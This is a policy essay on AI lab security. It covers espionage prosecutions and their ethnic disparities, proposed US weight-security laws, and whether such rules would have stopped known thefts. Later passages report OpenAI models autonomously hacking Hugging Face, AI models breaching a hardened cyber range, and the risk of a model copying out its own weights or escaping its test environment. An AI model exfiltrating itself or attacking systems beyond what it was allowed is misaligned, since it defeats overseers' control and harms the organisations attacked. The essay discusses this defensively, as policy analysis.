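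In *Red Scare?*, Fang and Li (2021) tried to separate prejudice from differences in offending. If prosecutors charge Chinese suspects on weaker evidence, more of those cases should fail, however many Chinese spies there are. Of the 99 defendants with Chinese names whose cases had ended, 30 (30.3%) had their cases dismissed or were acquitted, compared with 39 of 215 other defendants (18.1%).

In Fang and Li's model, a prosecutor gains 1 from each conviction and loses *t* on each prosecution. If a suspect is guilty with probability *g*, prosecuting is worth *g* − *t* on average, so the prosecutor is indifferent when *g* = *t*. Potential spies respond to the risk of prosecution until *g* = *t* for everyone in a group, so the group's conviction rate equals *t*. The results imply a *t* of about 0.70 for defendants with Chinese names and 0.82 for the others. Fang and Li define prejudice as a lower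 *t* for one group, which makes prosecutors willing to charge its members at a lower probability of guilt.

Without that model, the comparison of averages could mislead. Suppose prosecutors bring only cases with at least a 60% chance of conviction. Most Chinese cases might be just above 60%, perhaps because evidence in China is harder to get, while most others are near 90%. A larger share of Chinese cases would then fail even though the standard is the same. Fang and Li therefore also compared only the cases they considered marginal, and found the same pattern.

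The collapse rates also leave out all 33 fugitives in the sample, 24 of whom had Chinese names. If courts had convicted every fugitive, the rates would have been 24% and 17%, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. But that assumption is extreme. Fang and Li cite Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee who stayed in China for years after her indictment and was then acquitted by a jury on every count.

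The studies give moderately good evidence that prosecutors accepted weaker cases against Chinese defendants. They can't show how much Chinese espionage there is, as the law professor Margaret Lewis pointed out in response to Kim. But if she and other critics are right that investigators concentrated on people with links to China, the 32-fold difference in known spies partly reflects where investigators looked.

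### Ding's jury and the attempts to revive the programme

Ding's lawyers argued that prosecutors had removed prospective jurors because they were of Chinese descent, and that the reasons prosecutors gave were a pretext. In an American trial, each side may remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason, but not because of their race. If the other side objects, the lawyer who removed the juror must give a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether it is genuine. Judge Chhabria found the prosecutors' reasons credible, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026).

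A challenge like Ding's depends on the motive for particular decisions, which a statistical pattern can't establish. Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post that Haoyang Yu, a Chinese American chip designer, also failed to persuade a judge that prosecutors had singled him out for his ethnicity, even though a jury had acquitted him on 20 of 21 counts.

Some members of Congress want the China Initiative back. The House passed a bill that would restore it "in all but name", a civil rights advocate told AIP, a physics organisation. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package that directed the Justice Department to revive the programme, according to Advancing Justice | AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. The committee's chair, Tom Cole, called this necessary to counter Chinese technology theft. After more than 80 groups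 objected, lawmakers removed the instruction before the final vote in January 2026.

Prosecutors don't need the programme to pursue theft. They charged Ding two years after it ended.

### What suspicion costs

Wrongful accusations can leave researchers in debt. Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas whose prosecution also failed, borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars from relatives and fellow churchgoers to pay his lawyers, according to Freedom House.

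Critics also say that suspicion drives talented researchers to China. A famous precedent is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who worked in California. American officials accused him of being a communist but never charged him with a crime. He left for China in 1955 and helped build its missile programme.

Evidence of a similar exodus from AI is weaker. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and only ten had gone to Chinese ones. But a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which the White House later accused of copying Anthropic's Fable. Nothing in the paper suggests that suspicion drove him out.

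The United States seems to have lost more ground through researchers who never came than through those who left. In 2019, 56% of the top researchers with Chinese first degrees were at US institutions. MacroPolo's shares for 2022 imply that this had fallen to about 34%, since people of Chinese origin made up 47% of the whole sample and 38% of the US-based group, which was itself 42% of the sample. Their number in the United States probably didn't fall, because the conference had almost doubled in size, but the country attracted a much smaller share of China's growing supply. By 2025 nearly 70% of the conference's China-educated researchers had stayed in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

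Suspicion is one possible cause among several. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. But Sheehan and Zhuang also point to visa delays, pandemic travel bans and the rise of Chinese companies where researchers can now do frontier work at home. Nobody seems to have measured how much each contributed. A lab that refused to hire Chinese-born researchers would certainly lose them, though, and some would presumably go to its Chinese competitors.

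### Vetting by conduct and access

Thiergart wants American labs to withstand the most capable states, but she doesn't think they have time to do it with American citizens alone. Non-citizens fill critical technical posts, and government security clearances take too long for the industry. She would treat "anybody who wants to be on Team USA" as an asset if they can pass a new kind of vetting, but she did not say what it would check.

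Google presumably knew Ding's nationality when it hired him. It did not know about his second job, his uploads, or that someone else was scanning his badge while he was in China. A lab can check any employee for such activity and limit what each person can copy.

Monitoring conduct alone would not reveal someone whose family is under threat. CSIS, as quoted in The Washington Stand, calls nationality "a predictive factor for espionage" because people who have close relatives in China or plan to return are easier to coerce, but says that ethnicity is not one. A lab could ask all its staff about relatives whom a foreign state could threaten, scholarships that require reports, and outside jobs. Chinese-born employees would have more to declare, so even a neutral rule would burden them more. But it would not treat an American of Chinese descent with no such ties as a risk, and it would also cover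 people like Charles Lieber, the American chemist at Harvard whom a jury convicted of lying about his ties to China.

The lab would also need employees to answer honestly and to report any approach from a foreign government. They are less likely to do either if they expect to lose their jobs for it. The FBI was able to lure Xu Yanjun to Belgium because the GE engineer he had been cultivating agreed to cooperate.

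## Security requirements and whether they follow from the cases

Checks on conduct and limits on access would protect a lab from dishonest employees wherever they were born. Advocates want governments to require these measures, which assumes they would stop the thieves who matter. Most of the rules written so far let each company choose its own level of security.

### Rules adopted and proposed

| Measure | What a lab must do about security | Status |
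|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI, October 2023 | Report how it protects its training runs and weights | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department's diffusion rule, January 2025 | Get a licence to export the unpublished weights of the largest models | The department dropped it in May 2025 |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Set a security goal that covers outsiders and insiders; report serious breaches within five days | In use; companies choose whether to sign |
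| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| US defence act for 2026, section 6601 | Nothing; the NSA writes guidance | Law since December 2025 |
| US defence act for 2026, section 1513 | Follow Pentagon security rules, if it is a Pentagon contractor | Law since December 2025; the Pentagon has to write the rules |
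| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; it may show models to the government before release | In force since June 2026 |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Nothing; the NSA writes a "playbook" | Not law as of early 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish and follow a plan that covers weight security; pay for yearly audits; report weight theft within 72 hours | Bill of July 2026 |

Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their developers had to tell the government who held the weights and what physical and digital protections they used, but the order set no minimum standard for those protections. The diffusion rule, which mainly concerned AI chips, used the same threshold. Two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Export rules like this restrain developers more than thieves, who are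 already breaking the law, though the diffusion rule also set security conditions for some foreign data centres.

The department used export controls again in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to foreigners, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that could expose the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The government can evidently act fast against a lab, but here it was worried about misuse of a model that Anthropic was offering to users, and there had been no theft.

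Congress has passed two relevant provisions, both in the annual defence act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. The text sets no deadline. Companies can choose whether to help with the guidance, and none has to follow it.

U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a House bill with a Senate counterpart, is more ambitious. The playbook it calls for would cover weights, "core insights" and insiders, and would describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government facility. The bill defines theft broadly enough to include exploiting a model's public interface, which could cover distillation. But it defines the thieves as states and "other highly resourced actors", a definition Ding hardly fits,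 and it says the passage on government involvement authorises no regulation.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) has more force because it works through contracts. It requires the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys and impose them on contractors. The rules must cover weights, source code and the methods used to develop a system. At the strictest level, they must require protection similar to that used for computers holding military and intelligence secrets. A lab that sells the same model to the Pentagon and the public might have to protect the weights to that standard everywhere, but it could avoid the rules by giving up the contract.

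The Pentagon must also weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this approach with a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins". They expect Congress will have to press the Pentagon to take security seriously.

At state level, SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. A developer has to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so it would not have to report that an intelligence service had quietly copied them. The EU code has no such condition, and it also covers cases where a model copies out its own weights. Most leading American developers signed the code's security chapter, but Meta refused. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that nearly all the state and international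 frameworks it compared call for protecting weights against unauthorised access.

U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to what advocates mean by mandatory security. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for developers' plans, and licensed outside bodies would judge whether the largest developers' plans were adequate. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to weights even if it harmed nobody. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. Cybersecurity Dive reported that another House bill would have the Government Accountability Office audit the security of model weights.

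The White House has favored voluntary measures over requirements. Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but does not require labs to guard their weights. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out mandatory licensing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), Trump had postponed a broader version in May, reportedly after technology executives objected.

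In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft Senate bill would override the state laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models.

### How little the rules owe to the cases

None of these measures cites an espionage case in its operative text, but that alone proves little because laws seldom name the events that prompted them. Sponsors of the Readiness Act did talk about China and theft. Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'* presents the bill as a response to threats from China, and Senator Todd Young, who sponsored the Senate version, told MeriTalk's readers that foreign adversaries were racing to steal advanced AI.

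A different kind of incident has had a more visible effect on lawmakers. In July 2026, lawmakers introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems. They cited what Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* calls the inadvertent and autonomous hack of Hugging Face, an AI company, by OpenAI's models. Six weeks later, two House members announced a bill on security standards for AI agents after the same breach (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

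Outside Congress, Arnold's *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) uses the Google indictment to argue that the authorities catch spies only after they have got in, and that labs therefore need cleared staff, government-audited data centres and a system that treats the riskiest models as state secrets. The article predates Ding's acquittal. His point about timing still holds, since Google did find out late, but it found an engineer with a start-up, and Arnold's remedies are designed for a much more dangerous threat.

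### Company promises and a national sprint to SL5

Anthropic has published the most detailed security commitments, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, found other companies' plans much weaker. Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2, which does not cover insiders, for a model that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely.

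These criticisms concern plans from 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

Nevo gives two reasons why companies won't protect themselves enough. A company bears only part of the harm from a theft or a sabotaged model, and one that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't will fall behind them. The second reason is a good argument for a legal requirement, regardless of who the thieves are, because a rule that binds every lab removes the disadvantage of going first.

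Nevo proposes that the government develop the tools for SL5 over two or three years, so that labs could adopt them quickly if necessary. Federal agencies would help with vetting, and the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, sometimes with an employee's credentials. The government would first build small secure data centres that could run models but not do the main training. It would then build full-scale centres, which it would own and jointly operate, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo bases these proposals on the growing importance of AI and the known ways of breaking into a company, not on any espionage case.

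### Would the measures have stopped the thieves?

Three cases with well-documented methods can test the fifth premise, that mandatory security would prevent the theft. Ding copied files from a work laptop. Park, the Samsung engineer, wrote a chip recipe into a notebook and left for CXMT. Xu Yanjun's section of the Ministry of State Security recruited engineers, hacked visitors' computers and kept trying for years.

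| Measure | Ding | Park | An intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Not if set for weights; yes if they block personal cloud accounts | No | Slows the theft of weights, not of insights |
| Access on a need-to-know basis | Would have reduced what he took | Only if nobody needed the whole recipe | Forces it to recruit more people |
| Staff vetting | Not at hiring; later checks might have helped | Probably not | Catches some planted or vulnerable employees |
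| Isolated data centres | No, unless the documents were inside | No | The best protection for weights |
| Incident reporting | No | No | Does not stop the first theft; may stop the next |

Ding's documents were small enough that he could have sent them out within a few months even under a strict limit on outgoing data. A simpler rule, blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, would have stopped the method he used. He could still have photographed his screen, as one of the former Samsung employees did with the recipe, but photographing 14,000 pages would have been slow and conspicuous.

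Need-to-know access would have helped at Google, though it is hard to say how much. Ding worked on software that coordinates chips, and some of what he took, such as the designs of a network card, seems far from that work. With stricter limits, he might still have had access to the material on his own specialty, which was what he planned to sell.

Compartments are more useful against an intelligence service, which may need to recruit several employees to assemble a secret. Suppose each employee it approaches has a 30% chance of reporting the approach (an invented figure). If the service needs one recruit, it has a 70% chance of going unreported. If it needs three, the chance falls to about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and if it needs five, to about 17%. This calculation holds only if the employees decide independently, so it fails if one of them recruits the others. They must also recognise that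 they are being recruited, and the GE engineer, whom Xu met under a false name, did not.

Google hired Ding about three years before a Chinese start-up offered him a job, so a background check at hiring could not have found the offer. Repeated questions about outside work might have made him hesitate, or he might have lied, as he did to Google's investigator. A working alert for badge scans in California combined with logins from China would have been more useful than any interview. Vetting would have found little on Park, a long-standing engineer who decided to take a better-paid job. The court that sentenced Jeon doubted that Samsung paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets, which suggests higher pay as another precaution.

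Isolated data centres are the strongest defence on the list for weights, but they protect only what is inside them. Ding took pages that engineers read at their desks on an internal network, which this defence would not cover. A lab could move all its research onto the isolated network too, but that would make work much less convenient, and it would not stop employees from leaving with what they had learned.

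Incident reporting cannot stop a theft that the company hasn't noticed. Google reported Ding to the FBI about a week after it learned of his presentation in Beijing, so a 72-hour rule would have brought that report forward by a few days at most. The FRONTIER Act counts unauthorised access to weights as an incident but not the theft of documents, so neither Ding's theft nor the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum would have been reportable on that ground.

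The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a Senate bill, uses a wider definition that includes attempts by a foreign adversary, or someone acting for one, to obtain a lab's intellectual property through insiders or "covert affiliations". Whether Ding's theft met that definition would depend on whom he was working for. Google could not have known that in the first few days, and a jury and a judge later disagreed about it. A duty to report any large theft of secrets, whoever was behind it, would be easier to follow. It would also give the government a count of these thefts, which nobody has now.

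The rules as drafted fit the cases badly. They focus on model weights, which no one in the known cases took, and a lab could obey all of them and still lose what Ding took or what Park wrote down. The measures that would have stopped Ding are cheap and ordinary, and Google had versions of several of them that failed. Legally requiring an alert does little good unless someone tests whether it goes off, which is a good reason to prefer attack exercises like Nevo's to published plans.

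The premise is more plausible if "prevent" means making theft slower, harder and more likely to be noticed. Output limits, compartments and isolation each force an intelligence service that wants the weights to use riskier methods. Nobody has shown that all of them together would stop a state's best effort. But a service that can make that effort against only a few targets would have to give up another target to attack a well-defended lab.

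### Reasons for security without a Chinese case

Criminals give labs a reason to reach at least SL3, because they could profit from a stolen model without running it, by selling it or demanding a ransom. Other governments have motives too. Prosecutors have alleged Saudi contacts in the bugging of OpenAI's office, and Arnold adds that Russia's intelligence services are capable of stealing from the labs. Nearly all the measures above work regardless of the thief's nationality.

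AI systems themselves have recently become a security threat. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, below the $1,000 limit that RAND's 2024 scale set for amateurs, its weakest category of attacker.

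The test made some things easier for the models because their safeguards were off, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A real lab would have a security team, and OpenAI's safeguards should block such a request. But someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. The models best at hacking are therefore among the things a lab most needs to protect, because each theft could make the next one easier.

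Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Nevo warns that defenders tend to be slower, because a company has to test and approve a new tool before relying on it, while an attacker can try it immediately. If that is right, attackers will have the greatest advantage just after a new model appears.

The last reason is that a model might copy out its own weights or attack systems outside the lab. OpenAI's models attacked systems at Hugging Face. The Senate's military AI bill lists a model's autonomous attempts to copy out its weights alongside theft by outsiders, and the FRONTIER Act makes loss of control of a model reportable. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the act, interprets it as requiring a report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its testing environment. It also expresses doubt that any networked environment can be made truly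 secure, so labs might have to file such reports often.

Only some of the measures that protect against spies also protect against an AI model. Output limits and isolation restrain a model as well as they restrain a spy. Vetting staff does not restrain a model, and a need-to-know rule helps only if the lab applies it to AI agents as well as to people, because an agent that writes code with an engineer's permissions can open whatever the engineer can.

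Advocates would do better to base the case for protecting weights on these reasons. The institute can repeat its test and others can check the method, whereas the claim that China has already stolen from the labs depends on anonymous sources and an undisclosed total. The events of August 2026 would not have weakened these reasons either. An advocate could have told Congress that labs need security because AI systems can break into networks, and that argument would not have depended on what Ding intended in April 2023.

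Concern about China unites people who agree on little else. The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute welcomed AI security provisions in the defence act, and so did Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants more regulation, in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. Advocates who argued from the risk of runaway models instead would lose the support of some of the institute's allies.

The threat from China also affects how much security labs need. The threat from criminals and careless insiders is enough to justify SL3, but until recently only the threat from a leading state could justify the expense of SL5. This may be changing as AI makes small gangs more capable. If so, labs will need something like SL4 whatever China does. But if AI helps defenders as much as attackers, the case for the top levels still depends on what leading states want, and China is the most likely of them to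 want American models. The evidence for this is the record of Chinese espionage in other industries, which is much stronger than the record at AI companies.

### Objections to stronger security

The most practical objection is that security slows research, including research on making AI safe. Much safety research consists of experiments on the newest models, such as trying to trick them, retraining them or examining their internal workings. Security staff would have to approve more of these experiments, and researchers could discuss the results with fewer colleagues and use fewer tools.

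Output limits would especially hinder researchers who study a model's internals. If a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 two-byte numbers in each layer for every token it reads, recording them all takes 2 megabytes per token. Under RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, a researcher could export the record of one token every five hours. Even a limit of one gigabyte a month would allow only 500 tokens, or about 375 words.

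Researchers can avoid most of this by doing the analysis inside the protected area, next to the model, and taking out only the conclusions. A lab has to set up the computers, software and support for this in advance. Nevo similarly proposes developing the tools now and using the strictest ones only when a model is dangerous enough to need them. He is right that having the option does not slow anyone down, but using it would still slow research, probably when a lab most wanted to study its new model. Some people who fear AI would welcome slower progress on capabilities, but they can't assume that safety work would slow down less.

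Secrecy is a separate worry because outsiders learn about dangerous models partly through published research, independent testing and employees who sometimes talk to reporters. A lab with compartments, clearances and a duty to guard secrets could more easily hide a safety problem, and could treat someone who exposed it as a leaker. Arnold, who has written books about the harms of government secrecy, still wants to classify the most dangerous models and the methods behind them.

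Labs can keep weights secret without hiding anything the public needs to know, because people can read a test report without access to the weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could redact security details from what it publishes, but would have to justify each redaction and send the government the full version. Auditors would see everything, on the company's premises if necessary. CSIS found that whistleblower protections are common in the frameworks it compared. These safeguards address the objection to secrecy fairly well for weights but less well for algorithmic insights, because a rule against discussing how a lab trains its models also stops people from discussing whether it trains them safely.

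Some critics fear that stricter security would intensify the race with China. If American labs worked in government-owned facilities with security-cleared staff, Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that Washington was running a military project and start their own. Scientific contact between the two countries would shrink, making an agreement on limits less likely. Supporters can reply that protecting the labs threatens nobody and takes nothing from China. That is convincing for locks, output limits and audits, which a bank might also use, but less so for a national programme run by the Pentagon, especially if its backers describe it as a way to win.

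A subtler version of the worry concerns incentives, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose being first to build a powerful AI is worth 100 to a country if nobody copies it, but only 40 if a rival steals it. With a 50% chance of theft, being first is worth 70 on average. If security reduces that chance to 10%, the average rises to 94. Being first is then worth about a third more, so the leader has more reason to hurry. The rival can no longer count on catching up by theft, so it has more reason to spend on its own research or turn to sabotage.

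The same change also makes it easier for the leader to slow down. If the leader is twelve months ahead and a theft would wipe out the lead, its expected lead rises from 6 to 10.8 months, so it could spend several months on safety tests without expecting to fall behind. Security therefore increases the reward for speed but also leaves more time for caution, and the calculation doesn't show which a government or company would choose. People who don't trust the labs to choose caution should want rules about how labs use their lead as well as security requirements.

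Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, worry that rules about guarding weights will turn into rules against publishing them. The rules drafted so far mostly avoid this. SB 53's security duty applies to unreleased weights, and the FRONTIER Act's applies to nonpublic ones. The diffusion rule did not control published weights or private models weaker than the best open ones. But under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights of an existing model would count as a substantial change that calls for a new risk assessment.

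The worry is reasonable, because the two positions conflict over the most dangerous models. If a model's theft would be a catastrophe, its developer can't safely publish it either. The positions don't conflict over weaker models, and open release limits what security can achieve, because guarding a model protects very little once anyone can download one that is just as good. Chinese developers are about seven months behind and many of them publish their weights, so a lab may need to keep a typical model safe for less than a year, though it will always have a newer one to protect.
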